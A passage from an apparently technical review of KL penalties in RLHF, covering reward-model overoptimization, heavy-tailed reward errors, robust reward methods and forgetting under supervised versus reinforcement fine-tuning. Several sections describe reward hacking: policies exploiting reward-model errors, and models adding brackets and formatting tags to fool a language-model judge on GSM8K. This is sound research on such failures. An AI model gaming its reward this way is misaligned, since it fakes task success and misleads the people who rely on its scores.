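The bound has two terms because two things limit how well a policy can select responses. A policy within K nats of the reference can be about as selective as taking the best of e^K random responses. The M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, about 2pM of which suit the prompt, and provide no information about any others.

Suppose 1% of responses suit a prompt. With 10,000 comparisons, the data term is 5.3 nats, and raising the KL limit above that cannot raise the bound. With 100,000 comparisons, the data term is 7.6 nats, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats of drift.

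Aouad and colleagues tested how the best achievable reward grows with data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained small reward models on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each small reward model, they drew up to 8,192 responses per prompt from a fixed model and found the number of draws that gave the highest gold score. With the smallest reward model, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak score, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80% for the square root of M and 57% for M. The difference between the two logarithmic forms was too small to choose between them, but the square root of ln M fit better in tests with larger reward models.

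The result also held when they reweighted the sampled responses with the formula for the optimal penalised policy, and when random noise reversed a third of the labels. But they only selected and reweighted responses from a fixed model and never trained a policy. Reinforcement learning uses more KL for the same improvement, so their KL limits in nats may be too strict for it.

### Rare responses with very large errors

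All these curves depend on the assumption that a policy must move some distance before it can exploit the reward model badly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this assumption can fail when the reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. A policy can then have an arbitrarily high learned reward and an arbitrarily small KL, with almost no change in true quality.

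The proof constructs such a policy by making responses with very large errors slightly more common. If the reference gives these responses with total probability q and the new policy gives them with probability s, the KL is

s ln( s / q ) + (1 − s) ln( (1 − s) / (1 − q) )

Suppose the chance that a response from the reference model has an error above x is either 1/x³ (heavy-tailed) or e^(−x) (not heavy-tailed). In each row of the table, the new policy gives responses with errors above the stated size just often enough to raise the average learned reward by at least 10.

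| Size of error | Share of responses | KL if the chance is 1/x³ | KL if the chance is e^(−x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

When the reward errors have heavy tails, the policy can reach the same average reward with less and less drift from the reference by using rarer and larger errors. In the last row, it behaves like the reference 99.9% of the time. When the tails are light, larger errors are so rare under the reference that using them requires as much KL as before.

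The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. With a fixed β, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the learned reward and the KL would both grow without limit, which could still improve true quality. They are more worried about training that caps the KL or adjusts β to reach a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Once the KL is fixed, the policy can raise its reward further by making its errors more extreme. Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents this but can distort tasks where extreme outcomes matter, such as trading shares.

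Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. On 16,000 responses generated by Llama 7B-chat, the Starling model's scores were approximately normal. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers then searched for inputs with extreme scores. If a policy gave the highest-scoring input they found as 1% of its responses, its KL would be about 13 nats and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. These reward models appear to be light-tailed. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and the researchers tested the rewards rather than the errors in them.

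A weak penalty can also be unsafe when the reward model's errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality grows without limit as β approaches zero if quality has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, gold scores fell, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors were not independent of quality. They give an example in which the errors average zero at every level of quality but are large only for mediocre responses. The highest-scoring responses are then mediocre ones that the reward model overrates.

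### Restraining a faulty reward or repairing it

If the penalty mainly guards against errors in the reward, it should help more when the reward is easier to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues compared two kinds of reward on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained the same models with either a rule that checked the final answer or a small language model that scored the answer from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on test problems in per cent.

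| Model and reward | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, rule | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| 1.5B, rule | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| 0.5B, language-model judge | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| 1.5B, language-model judge | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With the rule, the KL penalty lowered accuracy or made little difference. With the judge, it raised the larger model's accuracy from 1.9% to 55.5%. Without a penalty, models learned to add brackets and formatting tags that fooled the judge. The problems and starting models were the same for the rule and the judge, so the benefit came from the judge's weakness. The results for the 1.5B model come from single runs, but the difference in accuracy with the judge is very large.

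Gradient regularisation, shown in the last column, penalises the size of the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the policy's weights. This favours policies whose expected reward changes little when the weights change slightly. Ackermann and colleagues argue that errors in a reward often appear as sharp peaks, where a small change in a response greatly changes its score. Their method avoids such peaks without keeping the policy near a reference, and it beat the KL penalty in all four comparisons. They acknowledge that it could fail if a reward model were wrong over a broad, flat region.

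They also swept β on the Reddit summarisation task, using a 1-billion-parameter policy and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model, and plotted the gold score against the KL. No value of β matched the score they reached by periodically updating the reference model. The best policy found by sweeping β is therefore not necessarily the best one that a given reward model can produce.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that keeping the policy near a reference limits how far it is optimized for a faulty reward, but doesn't correct the reward and also limits real improvements. They propose changing the reward instead. Their method assumes that the true rewards may differ from the learned ones by up to a chosen total, δ, and looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from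 the best possible policy.

Suppose two responses have learned rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, and δ is 0.5. Their solution gives the responses probabilities of 60% and 40%, because the gap between the rewards is small compared with the possible error. If the second reward were 0.2, it would give the first response a probability of 100%. A KL penalty would also spread the probability in the first case, but in proportions that depend on how often the reference gives each response, which may be unrelated to where the reward model is unreliable.

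In experiments, this method reached a peak gold score of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A related method that guards against the worst possible reward, rather than the worst shortfall, peaked at only 0.79. A developer without a gold reward model would have to guess when to stop training to get these peak scores.

Another way to repair the reward is to collect new labels on the policy's current responses. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that each new reward model starts a fresh curve with the same a and b, and that the distances d add up. In the illustrative curve, a policy at 16 nats has a gold score of 1.23. Replacing the reward model once, halfway along d, would raise this to 2.61. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions, but the calculation agrees with the advantage Ziegler and colleagues saw from updating their summarisation reward model.

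### Abilities that the reward does not measure

The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reports the best-known test of whether a larger β preserves other abilities. RLHF with the usual penalty, β = 0.02, lowered scores on several public benchmarks. The table gives results for the largest model (175 billion parameters), prompted with a few solved examples.

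| Benchmark | GPT-3 | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about passages (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, everyday situations (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and BLEU measures the overlap between the model's translation and a human one. Both run from 0 to 100.

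OpenAI's team tested whether a stronger penalty alone could undo the losses. They raised β in steps up to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The reference was the original GPT-3 model, so the penalty pulled the policy towards the model whose scores they wanted to recover. The scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the learned reward dropped sharply. Using the SFT model as the reference gave similar results.

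Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage worked better. The extra term, weighted by a coefficient γ, rewards the policy for giving that text a high probability. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, setting γ to 20 or more restored both benchmark scores with only a small loss of learned reward. The team chose 27.8 for all model sizes. They used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning episode, which doubled the training time. Labellers liked the resulting models about as much as those trained without the extra text.

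A natural explanation is that the penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts. The reinforcement learning stage used about 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers, and more than 96% of the data was in English. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the customers' requests, and classification and question answering about 18%. A penalty on responses to such prompts does little to preserve the policy's behaviour on French passages or on reading tests in a fixed format. As in the linear example, a stronger penalty on the new task's inputs reduces learning without directly protecting the old abilities. Pretraining text covers a much wider range of inputs, including some that resemble the benchmarks.

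The experiment supports this explanation, but adding pretraining text changed both the inputs and the training signal. The new term rewards the policy for predicting real text, whereas the KL penalty rewards it for matching an earlier model. Applying the KL penalty to pretraining text would separate the effects of these two changes.

The strong penalty may also not have brought the policy back to GPT-3 even on the customers' prompts. The policy started as an SFT model whose outputs already differed from GPT-3's, and reverse KL pulls only weakly towards responses that a policy has almost stopped giving. The paper reports benchmark scores against β but not the KL that each run reached, so readers cannot tell how close the policies came to GPT-3.

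Adding pretraining text did not replace the KL penalty, since human ratings of the responses were poor at both β = 0 and β = 2. The added text also did not protect benchmark scores indefinitely. When the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

A developer who chose β from human ratings on the customers' prompts would have picked about 0.02 and missed the 18-point loss on SQuADv2. The 2026 experiments don't test for this kind of loss either. Ackermann and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues evaluated their models on new prompts of the kind used in training, which tests how reliable the reward is but not whether the model keeps unrelated abilities. A sweep can detect such forgetting only if it includes separate tests of the abilities the developer wants to keep.

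## Measurements of output drift and forgetting

The InstructGPT paper doesn't give each policy's KL, so its results can't show whether more drift went with larger losses. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measured both and found that the forward KL from the original model, measured on the new task's inputs, predicted most of the forgetting on unrelated tasks. This was unexpected, because the proven bounds on forgetting require the KL on the old task's inputs. If the finding held generally, developers could watch for forgetting without old data, but later measurements on language models found weaker and sometimes negative correlations.

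### Supervised and reinforcement learning on the same tasks

Shenfeld and colleagues (ICLR 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on four tasks. They trained the language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and tool use (writing calls to software), and trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot, to pick up a can in a simulator. The reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty, so any tendency to stay near the original model had some other cause.

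The example answers for supervised fine-tuning in mathematics and chemistry came from other models. DeepSeek-R1 wrote up to 16 solutions to each mathematics problem, and the researchers kept one with the correct final answer. GPT-4o did the same for chemistry. To measure forgetting, the researchers tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including ones for general knowledge, instruction following and coding, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

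They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best old-task performance each method reached at each level of new-task performance. With reinforcement learning, old-task performance stayed almost unchanged as the models learned. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell substantially, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on the old ones. Models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all showed this trade-off under supervised fine-tuning on the chemistry questions.

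Reinforcement learning can also cause substantial forgetting. Luo and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five recent reasoning tasks in a row, using GSPO, a relative of GRPO. Average accuracy was 70.1% when they tested the model on each task just after training on it, but 55.9% after training on the last task. They suggest that earlier studies used older or narrower tasks, on which forgetting is harder to see.

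### A digit task with several correct answers

Language-model runs take a lot of compute to repeat, so Shenfeld and colleagues looked for predictors of forgetting in a small three-layer network. Its new task was to look at a picture of a digit and name any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Many output distributions are therefore fully correct, as with a language model that can word a right answer in many ways.

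The researchers first trained the network on 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing, then on digits alone. They measured forgetting as the loss of performance on clothing. They used reinforcement learning, with and without a KL penalty, and supervised training on several sets of labels. In one set, every even digit was labelled 0 and every odd digit 1. In another, even digits were randomly labelled 0 or 4, and odd digits 1 or 5. Each method produced about 500 networks, including checkpoints saved during training.

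A quadratic function of the forward KL on digit images explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Networks trained with reinforcement learning and with supervised learning lay on the same curve. The two sets of labels gave different trade-offs between performance on digits and on clothing, but the same relation between KL and forgetting.

For the language models, the R² was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, and note that the errors around the curve average zero. But errors always average zero in an ordinary least-squares fit with a constant term, so a zero average doesn't rule out other causes.

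The table gives the R² of each candidate predictor in the digit task.

| Change from the original network | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Squared (L2) distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Weights, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Internal activations, L2 distance | 0.55 |
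| Internal activations, sum of absolute changes | 0.52 |

The Fisher-weighted measure resembles the penalty in elastic weight consolidation. Although the researchers computed its weights on old-task inputs, it predicted forgetting much worse than the KL on new inputs did. This may be because the Fisher approximation holds only for small weight changes, while the runs covered a wide range of learning rates.

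Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the claim that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes only a few weights. In their runs, few weights changed because the 16-bit number format rounded away many small updates. Training in 32-bit precision gave the same performance, and the updates were no longer sparse.

All four output measures in the table use digit images. The table leaves out the KL on clothing images, which equals the rise in cross-entropy loss when the original network has converged. The table favours output measures over weight measures, but without that KL it doesn't show that the new inputs (digits) are as informative as the old ones (clothing).

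### Training on the nearest correct labels

Drift and forgetting could be correlated across runs because some settings, such as a high learning rate, increase both. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore also deliberately varied the drift by changing the labels. For each digit image, they took the original network's probabilities, removed the labels of the wrong parity and rescaled the rest to add up to one. This gives the fully correct labelling that is closest to the original network.

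Suppose the original network outputs the probabilities in the first row for an image of an even digit. The other two rows show networks that are 99% accurate on that image.

| Network | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | Odd digits | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Trained on the nearest labels | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
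| Trained to answer 0 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.51 |

Supervised training on the nearest labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning and gave the best trade-off in the experiment. In a second test, a student network trained on the outputs of a teacher trained with reinforcement learning matched the teacher on both digits and clothing. In this task, therefore, the distribution a network learned mattered more than the training algorithm.

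This is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers chose the labels, but it doesn't completely isolate the effect of the KL. Labels close to the network's existing answers probably also require smaller changes inside the network, and those smaller changes could be the reason it forgets less of the old task.

For language models, a close counterpart to the nearest labels is a set of responses sampled from the original model, with the wrong ones removed. Chen and colleagues trained models on such data, a method they called Self-SFT, and found that it caused far more forgetting than reinforcement learning. After training on general-knowledge questions, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost an average of 34.6 points on other tasks with Self-SFT and 0.3 with GRPO. The KL from the original model was 39.3 with Self-SFT and 4.1 with GRPO. Training on data close to the original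 model's outputs therefore does not guarantee that the model stays close to the original, probably because the model overfitted the five or fewer sampled responses it saw for each prompt instead of learning the distribution they came from.

### Why reinforcement learning tends to stay close

Shenfeld and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why reinforcement learning drifts less. It concerns policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, with rewards of 0 or 1. Among the policies that always earn the reward and that the model can represent, training converges to the one with the smallest reverse KL from the starting policy. The proof describes training as two alternating steps:

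1. Sample responses from the current policy and keep only the correct ones. If S is the set of correct responses, any distribution q over S satisfies KL(q || π) = KL(q || π restricted to S) − log π(S). The kept responses follow π restricted to S, so they are the closest fully rewarded distribution to the current policy.
2. Fit the policy to the kept responses, by minimising the forward KL from their distribution to the policy.

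If the model can represent every distribution, one round is enough. In the earlier example with three responses, the reference gave A, B and C the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only B and C earned the reward. The theorem's policy gives them 0, 0.667 and 0.333. As β falls towards zero, the KL-penalised optimum approaches this policy too, so on this account reinforcement learning with no penalty gives the same result as with a vanishingly weak one.

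The theorem requires a finite set of responses and an exponential family of policies, each of which gives every response a positive probability. Some policy in the family must always earn the reward. The second step must be exact, or its errors must have a finite sum. Taken literally, two of these conditions conflict, because a policy that gives every wrong response a positive probability cannot always earn the reward. The result can therefore only describe a limit that training approaches. Shenfeld and colleagues add that neural networks do not generally form an exponential family, which may prevent exact convergence to the nearest policy.

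The condition on the second step also matters, because real training takes small gradient steps instead of fitting the kept responses fully. Suppose each of the three responses has one adjustable score before softmax, and training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward in tiny steps. Each correct response's score then rises in proportion to its current probability, so B's score rises faster than C's.

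| Policy when A has fallen to 1% | B | C | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest policy | 0.66 | 0.33 | 1.14 |
| Small gradient steps | 0.925 | 0.065 | 1.35 |
| Supervised training on C alone | 0.01 | 0.98 | 2.16 |

Policy gradient stays much closer to the original model here than training on an answer that the original model rarely gave, although it does not find the nearest policy. This tendency is enough to explain the smaller drift in the experiments.

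In an experiment on the chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues traced reinforcement learning's tendency to sampling from the current policy rather than learning from wrong answers. GRPO differs from supervised fine-tuning in that it trains on the policy's own responses and makes the wrong ones less likely. The experiment added a method that trained only on the policy's correct responses, and another that contrasted stored correct and incorrect responses from other sources. The first drifted and forgot about as much as GRPO, and the second about as much as supervised fine-tuning.

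### Weaker and negative correlations

Chen and colleagues tested the relation between KL and forgetting on their own Llama and Qwen models. They measured forward KL on 100 examples from the new task's evaluation set. Across all models, methods and tasks, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line explains about 27% of the variation in forgetting. The table gives their results for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. "Loss" is the average fall in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points. SFT means training on correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter model.

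| Method | Instruction following: KL | Loss | General knowledge: KL | Loss | Arithmetic puzzles: KL | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-SFT | 52.4 | 6.9 | 39.3 | 34.6 | 796.7 | 25.3 |
| SFT | 61.1 | 26.2 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 70.6 | −0.6 |

GRPO had the smallest KL and the least forgetting on every task, and this was also true when the model trained was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. KL was much worse at predicting which of the two supervised methods would forget less. The method with the larger KL forgot less in four of the six comparisons across the two models. A correlation between KL and forgetting that combines reinforcement learning and supervised training can therefore come largely from the difference between the two groups.

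KL is an even less reliable guide to forgetting when comparing different tasks. GRPO on arithmetic puzzles had a KL of 70.6 and no forgetting, while Self-SFT on general knowledge had a KL of 39.3 and lost 34.6 points. Response length may explain part of this. If the figures are totals over whole responses, as their size suggests, tasks with long answers will have a high KL even when the KL per token is low. A KL threshold chosen on one task would then not work on another.

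In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) measured KL per token, which removes the effect of length. They trained models on documents containing new facts, either invented news stories or biomedical texts, and correlated the KL on the training text with forgetting.

| Model | Documents | Correlation with loss in instruction following | Correlation with loss in mathematics |
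|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation comes from only six runs, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and none does. The biomedical texts also caused less forgetting, which left less variation for the KL to explain. These results fail to confirm a strong general relation, but they are too imprecise to establish a negative relation.

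*CRAFT* (2026) trains a model on a sequence of tasks and merges what the model learns from each new task into a component that several tasks share. Across 11 tasks, forgetting fell as drift, measured by KL, rose (rank correlation −0.65, p = 0.03). This happened because the method gives tasks with more drift a smaller weight in the merge, so the largest drifts did the least damage. The relation between drift and forgetting therefore depends on how the training procedure handles drift.

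The amount of an earlier behaviour that remains after a given drift can also depend on the starting model. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares two versions of a Mistral model, one trained with GRPO and one with the paper's own method, FRPO, after fine-tuning under 48 combinations of data and settings. Helpfulness collapsed once the KL passed about 0.3 per token. Throughout the range below that level, the FRPO version scored higher on safety than the GRPO version.

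### When new-task drift should track old-task damage

Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism to explain why drift on the new task should disrupt old abilities. A proof in *TMS* (2026) doesn't supply one, because it uses the KL on the old tasks' prompts, as Luo and colleagues' bound does.

The earlier linear example suggests one explanation. There, training on the new input, (1, 1), without a penalty always moved the output for the old input, (0, 1), half as far as the output for the new one, so the old loss rose by one eighth of the squared change in the new output. Across such runs stopped at different points, drift on the new input would predict forgetting with an R² of 1, even though the two inputs are different.

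Drift on the new input predicts forgetting here because every run moves the weights in the same direction and only the distance varies. A weight change of (1, 0) would cause drift on the new input without forgetting, and (1, −1) would cause forgetting without drift on the new input. New-task drift should therefore predict forgetting well when runs differ mainly in how far the weights move, as in a sweep over learning rates on one task with one starting model. It should predict forgetting less well when differences in the task, starting model or method also change the direction.

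Two of Shenfeld and colleagues' measurements fit this account. In the digit task, they compared each update with the direction in weight space that would most increase the loss on clothing. Updates that produced more KL on digits tended to point more in that direction. The researchers also measured how much training on the new task changed their language models' internal representations of unrelated text, using random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the supervised one scored 0.56, though their accuracy on the new task was similar.

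How much a model forgets depends on the old task. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained a model with SDPO, a method in which the teacher is a copy of the model that sees extra information. They compared the change in each test score with a measure of how much the test's text differed from the training text. Scores mostly rose on tests that were very similar to the training task or very different from it, and the largest losses came in between. After mathematics training, for example, accuracy fell from 62.9% to 58.7% on graduate-level science questions and from 81.6% to 74.5% on logic puzzles, but rose from 46.7% to 48.5% on a coding test. Wang and colleagues suggest that the tasks in between are similar enough for training to affect them but too different to benefit.

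A trained model has only one KL value on its new task, so we cannot tell from it which abilities have suffered. Padmanabhan and colleagues found a better indicator in how much each benchmark score had risen earlier, when developers turned the pretrained model into an assistant. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between these gains and the drops in score after ordinary fine-tuning was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth. Scores for instruction following, mathematics and coding had risen most and also fell most. Some of this correlation is automatic, because the gain and the drop are both calculated from the assistant's score, so a lucky result on one test raises both. But many of the changes were larger than 20 points, which is too much for luck to explain.

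### Predicting forgetting and preventing it

Even a reliable predictor of forgetting may be the wrong quantity to penalise. In the linear example, drift on the new input predicted forgetting perfectly, but penalising that drift reduced forgetting only because the model learned less.

Some drift is necessary for learning. A policy that answers a question correctly 30% of the time must move at least −ln 0.3, or 1.20 nats of reverse KL, to answer it correctly every time. A penalty discourages this necessary drift as well as any excess. Supervised training on another model's answers can produce a large excess, which a penalty can remove. Reinforcement learning already tends to stay close to the earlier model, so a penalty has less excess to remove and is more likely to hinder learning.

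Penalising KL on the new task's inputs can also weaken the relation between that KL and forgetting, which is the reason for using the penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues did not penalise KL in their language-model runs, so nothing in training favoured weight changes that keep outputs steady on the new task's inputs while altering them elsewhere. The penalty does favour such changes, and many of them are possible in a large network.

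The test with the nearest labels changed the training targets and added no penalty, so it supports choosing targets close to the model's existing outputs but doesn't establish whether a penalty helps. Luo and colleagues did penalise KL on the current task's inputs, at three model sizes. New-task accuracy fell consistently, and accuracy at the end of the task sequence did not consistently improve.

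## Experiments that add or remove the KL penalty

Finding out what the KL penalty does requires comparing training runs with and without it. Measuring the KL after training only shows how far the model drifted. The clearest tests use tasks with checkable answers, where a rule assigns the reward. These tasks have no learned reward model to exploit, so any benefit from the penalty must come from preserving old behaviour or from steadier training. Three groups have run such tests. One measured forgetting on unrelated abilities, one on earlier tasks in a sequence, and one on the training task itself.

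### One task, with and without a penalty

Chen and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, both with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one (β = 0). They tested each model on the two tasks it wasn't trained on, on competition mathematics and on two sets of safety prompts. Gains on the trained task and losses on the other tests were similar with and without the penalty, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following.

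The experiment was meant to explain why reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, and it is a good test of that question. Runs without a penalty also forgot little, so the penalty cannot be the main reason. The test is weaker evidence on whether a penalty would help a run that forgets a lot, because hardly any of these runs did. With the penalty on, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models lost at most 0.2 points on other tasks in five of six cases. The exception was Llama trained on instruction following, which lost 3.4 points, and removing the penalty changed the result in that case too.

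### On-policy data and the advantage estimate

GRPO differs from ordinary supervised fine-tuning in two other ways. It trains on the current policy's own responses, and it weights each response by its advantage, which depends on how far the response's reward is above or below its group's average. Chen and colleagues attribute GRPO's lower forgetting to the on-policy data. Their best evidence is a method they call Iterative-SFT, which samples new responses from the current model at the start of each pass through the prompts, keeps the correct ones and trains on them as supervised examples. It has no KL penalty and no advantage estimate. On two Qwen models, it roughly matched or exceeded the new-task accuracy of supervised training on a stronger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. Supervised training on responses saved from a GRPO run also caused only slightly more forgetting than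 GRPO.

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, a particular form of advantage estimate acts as a hidden regulariser. Both groups think the KL penalty matters little. To test the advantage-estimate explanation, Chen and colleagues trained models with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that weights each response by its reward alone. The table shows the gain on the new task and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

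| Model and new task | SFT: gain | Loss | REINFORCE: gain | Loss | GRPO: gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
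| Qwen, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 11.9 | −0.1 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

REINFORCE caused no forgetting in the general knowledge and arithmetic rows, which supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the advantage estimate mainly affects how much a model learns. The instruction-following rows fit that conclusion less well. Llama gained almost the same amount with both algorithms but lost more than twice as much with REINFORCE, and Qwen learned less with REINFORCE yet lost more. These are the only rows where reinforcement learning caused measurable forgetting, and the advantage estimate seems to have reduced it in both. On-policy data probably explains most of the difference from supervised fine-tuning, but the table doesn't rule out a smaller effect from the advantage estimate.

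### A model with two modes

Chen and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a simulation in which the target and the policy each consist of two bell curves. The target gives 75% of its probability to an old curve centred at −3 and 25% to a new one centred at 3.5. The policy's curves start at −3.5 and 0.5. Forward KL, which represents supervised fine-tuning, trains the policy on samples from the new target curve. Reverse KL, which represents reinforcement learning, trains it on its own samples. With a high learning rate, forward KL learned the new curve but lost part of the old one, and with a low rate it failed to reach the new curve. At the low rate, reverse KL moved one of the policy's curves to the new task's curve and left the other in place.

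That result depends on how far the policy has to move. In the main simulation, the policy's second curve starts 3 units from its target. When Chen and colleagues increased the distance to between 4 and 6 units, the policy trained with reverse KL began to lose the old curve too. They conclude that reinforcement learning can cause forgetting when the new task is very far from what the model already does.

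Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turn the simulation into theorems. They separate two kinds of forgetting: the old behaviour can lose its share of the probability, or it can keep its share but change. Let w be the old behaviour's share in the policy and a its share in the target. If the old and new behaviours never overlap and the policy already models each correctly, the two losses are

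forward KL on new data = −log(1 − w)

reverse KL to the target = w log( w / a ) + (1 − w) log( (1 − w) / (1 − a) )

The table gives both for a target that keeps 75% of the old behaviour.

| Old behaviour's share in the policy | Forward KL on new data | Reverse KL to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.39 |

Forward KL on new data is lowest when the old behaviour has disappeared, whereas reverse KL is lowest when it has its intended share. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that this also holds for overlapping bell curves. They also bound how strongly reverse KL can disturb an old curve that is already in the right place. The bound shrinks with exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the old and new curves in standard deviations, and this factor falls from 0.61 at a distance of 2 to 0.01 at a distance of 6. They guarantee fast convergence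 only for a policy that starts near the target, so the guarantee doesn't cover the distant starts from which Chen and colleagues saw forgetting.

The comparison favours reverse KL for a reason unrelated to its direction, because its target includes the old behaviour and the data for forward KL does not. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that forward KL also keeps the old behaviour if the training data includes it. If old samples make up 10% of the data, the old behaviour makes up 10% of the best policy.

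It is also unclear where a target that keeps the old behaviour would come from in practice. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan take it to be the target of KL-penalised reinforcement learning. For example, a reference model might give the old behaviour 75% probability on some prompt and the new one 25%, with only the new one earning the reward of 1. By the formula for the optimal penalised policy, the old behaviour's probability at β = 0.05 is then about six billionths. It stays at 75% only if both behaviours earn the same reward. For a related objective that gives extra weight to high rewards, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that the old behaviour's probability falls to zero unless the penalty is strong enough.

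The two-mode model therefore cannot explain why runs with β = 0 keep their old abilities. In those experiments, the old tasks have their own prompts, so old and new answers do not compete for the same probability. The old and new tasks share the network's weights, which the two-mode model leaves out. The Iterative-SFT experiments are better evidence for the on-policy explanation than the simulation or the theorems are.

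### Five tasks in turn

Lai and colleagues tested a model on datasets released two to seven years before it, so the model may have seen them in pretraining. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues chose five sets of image-based questions released between May and October 2025, covering medical images, map navigation, geometry, jigsaw puzzles and financial charts. They trained vision-language models on these sets in that order, using GRPO with either no KL penalty or β = 0.04. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

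| Model size | Penalty | Just after training on each task | After the last task | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | None | 55.90 | 44.29 | 11.61 |
| 2B | β = 0.04 | 48.82 | 42.32 | 6.50 |
| 4B | None | 59.34 | 48.46 | 10.88 |
| 4B | β = 0.04 | 58.67 | 52.15 | 6.52 |

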